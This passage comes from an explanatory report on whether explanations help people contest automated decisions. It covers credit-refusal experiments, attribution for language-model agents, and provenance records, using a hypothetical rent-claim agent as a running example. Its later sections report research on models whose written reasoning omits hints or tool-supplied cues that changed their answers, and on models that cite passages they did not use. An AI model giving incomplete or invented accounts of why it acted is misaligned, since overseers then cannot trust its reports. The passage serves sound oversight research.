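| Felt they had enough information | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about disagreeing | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

All the differences except the 0 were statistically significant. More than 90% of participants judged the two correct decisions correctly, whichever explanation they read.

The data list therefore made wrong data slightly harder to spot and flawed logic much easier to challenge. The gap for wrong data was only two percentage points, but it was wider for challenges that gave the right reason, and the lender's message said that it would reconsider only if the applicant gave a valid reason. According to the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), 69% of those who challenged the wrong-data refusal after reading the data list gave the right reason, compared with 80% after reading the factor list. Multiplying these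 figures by the shares who challenged at all shows that about 64% of everyone with the data list challenged the refusal for the right reason, against 76% with the factor list. For the ignored income, the data list did better, with about 31% against 16%.

Belton and colleagues suggest that a wrong entry stands out more in a shorter list. They cite Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who found in 2021 that more information could make a model's mistakes harder to detect. Belton and colleagues also suggest that people who see an algorithm's logic check whether the lender followed it rather than whether it makes sense. The effect of the rule supports this, since adding it to the third kind of explanation reduced successful challenges from 71% to 59% when one factor had outweighed everything else.

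The result may also have a simpler cause. For that applicant, the data list showed an income of £180,000 next to an average of £43,166, while the other messages left income out. The list gave participants the best argument against the refusal, although they could also have found the income in their profile. The experiment can't separate these causes, and the FCA's summary of *Credit where credit is due* says the researchers had not anticipated the pattern.

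People who read any of the three longer accounts of the algorithm's logic felt more confident about disagreeing with a wrong decision, but on average they were worse at it. A lender that only asked customers what they thought of its letters could easily choose one that leaves them less able to contest errors.

The percentages would probably be different at a real lender, where refusals are likely wrong much less often. In the study, three of the four refusals were wrong, so a participant who challenged every refusal would have scored 80%, almost as much as the best group's average. Participants weren't doing this, since about 94% accepted the correct refusal.

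It's also debatable whether the refusals with flawed logic were wrong. The researchers judged them by the likelihood of a missed payment within a year, but lenders have other criteria too. The applicant who earned £280,000 had a late payment and was using 80% of their credit limit, so the participants who accepted that refusal were not obviously mistaken. Because every participant received some explanation, the experiment doesn't show whether any explanation was better than none.

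### What the result means for the two families

None of the four explanations came from a provenance record. The factor list was similar to a feature attribution, but it used labels such as "most important" instead of numbers, and the algorithm was a small decision tree. The result is reasonable evidence that a short list of the inputs that affected a decision helps people spot an incorrect input. It also suggests that explaining a model's logic can make people less likely to question it.

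The factor list also gave an identical message about the debt collection account whether the account was real or an error, a limit that applies to model explanations generally. Participants could tell the two cases apart only by checking their profile. The loan applicant would have to rely on memory, which should be enough for someone who has never missed a payment but may not be for someone who has missed several.

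The data list resembles a provenance-based explanation that includes everything the software passed to the model. Its drawback was probably its length, not the source of its information. A lender could shorten such a list by using a model explanation to select the entries that affected the score, as Huynh and colleagues proposed.

Three of the four explanations listed the source of each item, which is the closest the experiment came to testing provenance. Adding sources and averages to the factor list made almost no difference to how many people challenged the wrong data. But the source column listed only "credit reporting agencies" or "you provided", and participants who could see the true figures in their profile didn't need the source. An applicant needs the source when deciding whom to ask for a correction, but the experiment ended before that step.

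One result is less encouraging about whether people take in explanations of the process. Every message said that the algorithm helped credit card officers find risky applications and did not make decisions on its own. When participants were asked afterwards how the lender made its decisions, only 46% of those shown the data list chose the right description, as did about 34% of those also shown the rule. Some of those who chose wrongly may still have understood the officers' role, because one of the other options also mentioned manual review. Still, the loan demonstrator produces a similar sentence, and many readers may not take it in.

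### Following the model's advice

Staff such as loan officers use explanations differently, because they have to decide whether to follow the model's recommendation. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) put 306 people recruited through Prolific in this position. Each participant judged ten loan applications alone, then saw the model's advice and could change their decisions. The model was right 70% of the time. One group received only the advice. Others could also explore SHAP values, counterfactuals and three other kinds of explanation, using either a dashboard or a chatbot.

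| | Advice only | Dashboard | Chat with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that were right | 62% | 65% | 63% |
| Final decisions that agreed with the model | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Accepted right advice after a wrong first judgement | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a right first judgement against wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Explanations made people agree with the model more often, whether or not it was right, and did not significantly improve accuracy. Most importantly for catching errors, participants who had judged an application correctly on their own usually gave up that judgement when the model disagreed and they could explore its reasons. He et al. think the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding.

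The percentages in the last two rows are rough because each group had about 61 people and the model was wrong on only three applications. The researchers added the language-model group after registering their study plan. That group used GPT-4. A current model might give better explanations, but it might also be more persuasive.

A similar experiment gives counterfactuals some support. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 lay people approve or refuse eight loans. Each group saw no advice, advice alone, or advice with a SHAP chart, an anchor rule, three similar applicants or three counterfactuals. The researchers told participants who received advice that the model was 83% accurate, but chose loans so that it was wrong on three of the eight.

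The SHAP charts did not significantly improve accuracy. Counterfactuals narrowly missed the study's threshold for significance, with a p-value of 0.015 against a limit of 0.01. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this large if there were no real effect.) The abstract nonetheless says that counterfactuals improved accuracy, based on a further analysis that separated cases where the model's advice was right from cases where it was wrong. The improvement seems to have come almost entirely from the cases where it was wrong. That would mean counterfactuals helped people resist bad advice without making them reject good advice, which is what a loan officer needs. But this result was exploratory, and another study would have to confirm it. Participants also rated counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP charts.

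Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with a model's help. Compared with no explanation, counterfactuals that gave a range of values for each input brought the estimates significantly closer to the true prices, but importance scores and single counterfactuals did not. People who had seen the ranges also chose to let the model decide more often afterwards, which was sensible because people tended to make larger errors on their own.

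The differences between the kinds of explanation were not significant, although the researchers call the ranges clearly superior. None of the explanations significantly improved how well people predicted the model's estimate for a new house, which is a more direct test of whether they understood the model.

A much larger body of evidence appears to favour explanations, but it doesn't establish that they help people find errors. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, and the gain was larger when the AI gave an explanation. The link with explanations may be due to other differences between the studies, and the analysis excluded simple predictive models, which would rule out most credit scoring. People can also gain by following a good model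 more often, without getting better at noticing its mistakes. Where studies also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse on average than the better of people alone and the AI alone.

None of the three experiments tested working loan officers, who know more about lending than the participants did and so might be harder to talk out of a correct judgement.

### From noticing an error to correcting it

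Belton and colleagues report that little is known about whether the various explanation techniques help consumers contest incorrect decisions. But much of the argument for a right to explanation is based on the assumption that they do. The EU's Court of Justice relied on this assumption in the Dun & Bradstreet case, and *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes philosophers who defend the right on similar grounds.

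A theoretical objection comes from *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), which argues that counterfactuals, LIME and anchors can show only that a model makes errors somewhere near a person's case. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that it would have approved them if their income had been lower. That looks absurd, so the model is probably wrong about one of the two cases. But the mistake could be the hypothetical approval, in which case the refusal was right. The objection is much weaker when the data are wrong, as in the loan example with the late payment, because the applicant can check that record against what they know.

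Even an applicant who is sure of the error may be unable to get it corrected. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists other obstacles, such as having no access to evidence, having nowhere to take a complaint, or facing reviewers who have no clear standard for deciding it. In the loan example, the evidence would be the record of the matching step, which the applicant could see only if the lender kept it and agreed to show it.

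Some applicants will try to qualify next time instead of complaining. Two studies of credit refusals in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that people's preferences among counterfactuals depended on how difficult each change seemed to them and which changes they would accept. The usual measures, closeness and the number of changes, often didn't reflect these preferences. This supports the objection of Barocas and colleagues that a distance calculated from a lender's data does not measure effort. However, preferring a change, such as paying off debts over a year, does not show that someone would carry it out.

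None of these studies followed refused applicants to find out whether they complained, had their data corrected or won a challenge. Challenging a decision in the FCA's experiment took one click and a reason from a list, whereas a US applicant may have to order a credit report, dispute an entry, wait about a month and apply again. A fall in complaints after a lender started sending more detailed explanations would also be hard to interpret, because customers might be satisfied or might have become worse at noticing flawed logic, as the FCA's participants did.

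None of these experiments tested explanations generated from a provenance record, either. Huynh and colleagues got their feedback on such explanations from staff. State and colleagues consulted legal specialists, who doubted overall that model explanations would let bank customers contest a decision, but did not ask any customers. A provenance-based letter could contain the crucial fact that the lender's software matched the late payment by name only, but an applicant might overlook it, as many of the FCA's participants may have overlooked the sentence about credit card officers.

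## What changes when a language model or an agent decides?

The lender's formula takes three inputs and returns a number. A language model takes in text and writes text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model that works in steps and can use tools between them, such as a database search. Suppose that a council uses an agent to screen claims for help with rent, and that its rules exclude anyone with savings above £16,000. One claim goes as follows:

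1. The agent reads the claim form.
2. It requests the claimant's bank statement, which shows savings of £1,640.
3. It writes a summary of the claimant's finances, which gives the savings as £16,400.
4. It searches the council's rulebook and gets five passages, one of which contains the savings limit.
5. It opens the claimant's old file, where a caseworker once noted a suspicion of undeclared work that nobody ever proved.
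6. It recommends refusal because savings of £16,400 are over the limit, and cites the passage with the limit.

The council's software then refuses the claim. The savings figure in the summary is ten times too high, but the stated reason follows correctly from it.

### Removing part of a document

A feature attribution for this refusal first needs a list of features. Single tokens are usually too small. *TabSHAP* (2026), which applies Shapley values to language models that classify rows of a table, gives the example of deleting the "5" from "Age: 50", which leaves "Age: 0" and makes the model respond as if the person were a newborn. *TabSHAP* therefore removes the whole field, name and value together. In longer texts the features can be sentences, passages or entire documents. Larger features take less computation to test but are less informative, since learning that the bank statement mattered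 doesn't show which line did.

Tests on text still need reference data, even though text can be deleted. If the council deleted the bank statement, the agent might refuse the claim for lack of evidence, and the test would measure the effect of a missing document rather than of the savings. Replacing the amount with a lower one would be a better test, but somebody would have to choose the lower amount, so the problem of choosing a reference remains.

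The output also has to become a number. A common choice is the probability of the answer that the model actually gave. A document d then gets the score

log P(answer | all documents) − log P(answer | all documents except d)

If the model would write "refuse" with probability 0.9 given everything and 0.3 without the financial summary, the summary scores log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) points out that this needs only one pass through the model per document, because the model doesn't have to write a new answer. However, the score covers only the exact wording. If removing a document led the model to refuse in different words, the probability of the original wording would fall even though the decision was the same.

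The council could instead let the agent write a new recommendation each time and check whether it still refuses. Most language models generate text partly at random, so two runs on the same documents can differ. *llmSHAP* (2025) warns that some of the defining properties of Shapley values may then not hold. Averaging over many runs helps but requires many times more computation.

The computation required is already large. Removing n tokens one at a time takes n runs, and exact Shapley values require every combination of tokens. Grouping tokens into features greatly reduces the number of combinations. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes a 200-token input that might form only 8 features, which cuts the combinations from 2²⁰⁰ to 256.

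A newer method keeps the individual tokens. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate the effect of removing each token, to within an error proportional to ε, with a number of runs proportional to

√log(1/ε) / ε

For ε = 0.01 this is about 215, before a constant factor, whether the prompt has ten thousand tokens or a million. Each run takes more computation than an ordinary one. The guarantee also requires the joint effects of many tokens to fade quickly, a condition that Liaw and colleagues call stability. Whether it holds depends partly on how the software "partly removes" a token, and there is no agreed method for doing this. Liaw and colleagues do it by reducing the model's attention to the token. They tested their method on a small retrieval task with Llama-3.2-1B, a tiny model by current standards. The method requires access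 to the model's internals, which a council that rents its model over the internet usually doesn't have.

### Which documents shaped the answer

Removing one document at a time also fails when the same fact appears twice. If two rulebook passages contained the £16,000 limit, removing either would change nothing, so both would score about zero. The model may even have memorised the second copy from its training data.

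In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested four attribution methods for this by comparing a model before and after extra training on some of the material in its documents. A method that measured how well each passage supports the answer should have ranked the passages the same way both times. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the overlap between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. Trinh and colleagues call the scores unfaithful, which seems too harsh, because a model that already knows the limit doesn't need the passage. But a low score is no reason to drop the passage from the evidence for the decision.

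A passage that a model cites may not be the source of its answer. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) gave models retrieved passages and a question, then changed a value in the passages, usually a date, and asked again. A model that repeated the original value must have taken it from memory. This happened for 1.2% of the claims they could test with the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 13.3% with the largest (14 billion parameters) and 15.7% with Llama-3.1-8B. The rates depend on the false value, and for the largest Qwen model they rose from 8.5% when the date moved by two to five years to 17.6% when it moved by more than a century. All six models tested are small and fairly old, so current ones may well behave differently.

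The four models with at least 3 billion parameters still cited a passage in 89% to 100% of the answers they gave from memory, about as often as in answers drawn from the passages. So if the council had recently raised its limit to £20,000 but the model had memorized £16,000, the model could cite the new rule in its refusal while applying the old one.

Abbas and colleagues used a standard program that checks whether a passage supports a claim, and it separated answers the model remembered from those it retrieved no better than chance. They suggest that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That explanation fits everyday use better than their test, where the edited passages contradicted the remembered value. The program still missed the contradiction, so it was probably weak too. The best of ten methods compared the probability of the disputed word with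 and without the passages. Given one remembered and one retrieved answer, it would rank them correctly about 79% of the time, compared with 54% to 67% for removing one passage at a time. They don't consider even the best method accurate enough to act on.

Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, keep three things apart: which documents the system retrieved, which of them it cited, and which changed the output when removed. Their measure of influence is

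0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in the citations

The table gives their labels and the counts for one question, whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The system retrieved ten documents.

| | Removal changes the output | Removal changes it less |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used: 1 | Hallucinated citation: 1 |
| Not cited | Uncited but influential: 7 | Low influence: 1 |

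The answer was right and both citations were the expected ones, so checking the citations alone would have shown no problem. But the seven uncited documents are weaker evidence than they seem. The average influence score was 0.97 out of 1, so even the two documents in the right-hand column must have scored at least 0.7. Removing almost any document changed nearly all the wording, which suggests that the score mostly measured rephrasing. The cut-off also adapts to each question so that at least about half the documents count as influential.

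In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi tested their system on 7,405 questions without its influence test because that test would have taken about eleven model runs per question. The system scored 71.55% for citing the expected documents and 53.53% for correct answers. The distinction between cited and influential documents is useful, but the paper doesn't show how often the two differ.

Some systems check each statement in an answer separately. Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *ProvenanceTrace*, split the output of a financial advice system into 23,093 claims and found supporting evidence for 87.4% of them, as judged by a language model. They did not compare the system with any alternative. Checking the rent claim against the bank statement would flag the £16,400. Checking it against all of the agent's logs might not, because they include the agent's own summary, which supports the figure.

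### Following a fact through several steps

That summary is a problem for attribution too. An attribution of the final refusal would probably point to step 3, where the £16,400 appears, and assign little weight to the bank statement. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) call this provenance collapse in *Tokengeist*. In their example, an airline's agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. Ordinary attribution points to the message that confirmed the cancellation, which doesn't mention insurance. The answer actually came from the customer's health reason and an insurance field in an earlier search result.

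Their solution is to repeat the attribution. The software finds the earlier steps that a sentence depends on, then the steps those depend on, until it reaches something that came from the user or the system's instructions. When it reaches a tool result, it moves to the request that produced it. For the rent claim, it should trace the refusal to the summary, then to the bank statement, then to the request for the statement. In tests with four models, single-pass attribution found 11% to 38% of the original sources, and the repeated version found 82% to 94%.

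The software needs only the transcript and can use a different model to read it, so it works for agents whose internals are secret. When it uses a different model, it shows where the information in an answer was available, but not necessarily what the original model relied on. Language models wrote the test's correct answers, and people checked only a sample of them.

### The reasons a model states

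The agent's output also includes a reason for refusing the claim. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Such text is a third kind of evidence. It is model output, unlike an attribution computed from the model or an independent record of events, and it can be wrong in the same way as any other output.

Researchers test whether a model's stated reasons are complete by changing an input. In a typical test from 2025, researchers at Anthropic, an AI developer, gave a model a question with a hint at the answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option A. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. If it didn't, the stated reasons had left out something that affected the result.

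The results depend heavily on what counts as mentioning a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) judged the same reasoning in three ways, using 10,276 cases in which hints had changed the answers of 12 openly available models.

| Method of judging | Share that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| Search for set phrases | 74.4% |
| The same search, then a panel of three language models | 82.6% |
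| Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the hint was a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

When the hint was the user's own opinion, the panel method gave 97.3% and Claude 53.9%, because models often mentioned the opinion without presenting it as a reason. The models' ranking also depended on the judge, with Qwen3.5-27B first by the panel method and seventh by Claude. A single percentage for how honest a model's reasoning is therefore means little unless we know how it was measured.

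How often models acknowledge a hint also depends on the type of hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), models acknowledged leaked grading information in 73.8% of cases on average, but acknowledged pressure to stay consistent with an earlier answer in only 34.2%. Commercial models have done worse on some tests. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) gave three of them medical questions with hints at a wrong answer, and the models followed the hints 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of the cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

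An agent gets much of its information from tools, and the most relevant test covers exactly that. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, evidence of a person's preferences, such as their politics. The same text arrived either in the user's message or as a tool result. The researchers counted how often the answer followed the preference while the reasoning did not record a decision to do so:

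unstated influence = share of answers that follow × (1 − share of those whose reasoning admits it)

If half the answers followed the preference and 40% of those did not admit it, the figure would be 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. In all 15 models, the figure was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages. Models also admitted the influence less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when a summary described it.

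Telling models to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed the gap in openness between tools and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In some of the seven, the gap narrowed only because the models became less open about the user's message. Gema and colleagues used a language model to judge the answers and the reasoning. A second judge gave different percentages but the same overall pattern.

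The caseworker's note in the rent claim reached the agent as raw text from a tool, the least favourable combination in that experiment. The experiment tested a political preference, whereas the note raises a suspicion of fraud, so the percentages don't carry over. But the agent's failure to mention anything except savings in its reasons is only weak evidence that the note played no part.

Asking the agent afterwards to explain its decision is unlikely to help. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted text into models' reasoning. The text reliably changed the answers, but the models rarely acknowledged this when asked. Comparing the reasoning from two runs may not reveal the cause either. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) finds that models often give very similar reasoning for opposite conclusions, although GPT-4o's reasoning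 did change.

Written reasoning that doesn't mention a hint may still be accurate in other respects. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) shows that an unmentioned hint can still affect the answer through the written reasoning, and that allowing longer reasoning raised the share of hints mentioned to as much as 90% in some settings. This is a fair defence of the reasoning as a partial account, but a claimant would still read a letter that left out the note.

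### Recording what an agent did

A provenance record of the rent claim has to include the agent's exchanges with the model. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C's PROV standard to record these exchanges. PROV already has agents, activities and entities, so the extension mainly adds more specific kinds of each.

| Element in PROV-AGENT | Kind in PROV | Rent claim |
|---|---|---|
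| AI agent | Agent | The screening agent |
| Tool execution | Activity | The financial assessment |
| Model invocation | Activity | The call that produced the summary |
| Prompt | Entity | The instructions and the bank statement |
| Response | Entity | The summary with £16,400 |
| Model | Entity | Its name, provider and settings |

A programmer adds a short marker to each tool, and the software automatically logs that tool's inputs and outputs. A wrapper around the language model does the same for prompts and responses. Someone who finds a wrong figure could search backwards to the step where it first appeared, and forwards to every later step that used it.

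Souza and colleagues tried this on a workflow modelled on metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US. A language model chooses the settings for each layer, and one bad choice can affect later layers. They showed that five kinds of query work, but did not measure how often the queries lead to the real cause of an error. One query is meant to return the reasoning behind a decision, but it retrieves the model's response, which has the same weaknesses as any other stated reason.

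In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) argue that an agent's saved execution states, which contain messages, tool calls and their results, cannot in general be used to reconstruct reliably why it acted. In their example, an agent that investigates database failures checks the same component in two runs, once because it is working through a list and once because of a code in the error message. The saved tool calls are identical. The model's text may contain the reason, but it may also omit it or give one made up afterwards. It is just as hard to recover how the agent interpreted a result and how that affected its plan.

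Vispute and Kadam accept that someone could extract reasons from the saved text, but argue that the results would be too unreliable and inconsistent to compare across thousands of runs. They propose that the agent fill in three fields at every step: why it is acting, what it concluded from the result, and what it will do next. These fields make reasons easier to search, but the paper acknowledges that they are still the agent's own statements.

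Their answer to this problem can check an agent's actions but not its motives. Separate software, which the agent can't alter, logs every tool call and compares the log with the agent's account. It would catch an agent that reported searching one region's records when it had searched another's. The authors work on Oracle's cloud services and have tried the approach on one agent there, but their evaluation is still under way.

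### What the trace of the rent claim settles

Suppose that the council kept a complete trace of the six steps.

| Question | What the trace shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Where did £16,400 come from? | The statement has £1,640 and the model's summary has £16,400 | Why the model wrote the wrong figure |
| Which limit did the agent apply? | The search returned the passage, and the agent cited it | Whether the limit came from the passage or from memory |
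| Did the old note matter? | The model received it before recommending refusal | Whether it affected the recommendation |
| Why did the agent open the old file? | When it made the request, and any reason it stated | Whether that was the real reason |

The first row is enough to overturn the refusal because it shows that the bank statement contradicts the decision. The claimant doesn't need to know why a language model added a digit.

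The second and third rows require experiments. Vispute and Kadam describe a "mock replay", which reruns an agent on its recorded tool results without touching live systems. They intend it for comparing models and instructions, but the council could also use it to change one result at a time. If the council raised the limit in the retrieved passage to £20,000 and the agent still applied £16,000, that figure came from memory.

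To test whether the note influenced the agent, the council could correct the savings to £1,640 and run the last step 20 times with the note and 20 times without it. If the agent recommended refusal eight times with the note and once without, the note probably influenced the recommendation, whatever reasons the agent gave. One run of each would not be enough, because the outputs vary by chance. The council would also need the same version of the model, which the supplier may have withdrawn by the time the claimant appeals.
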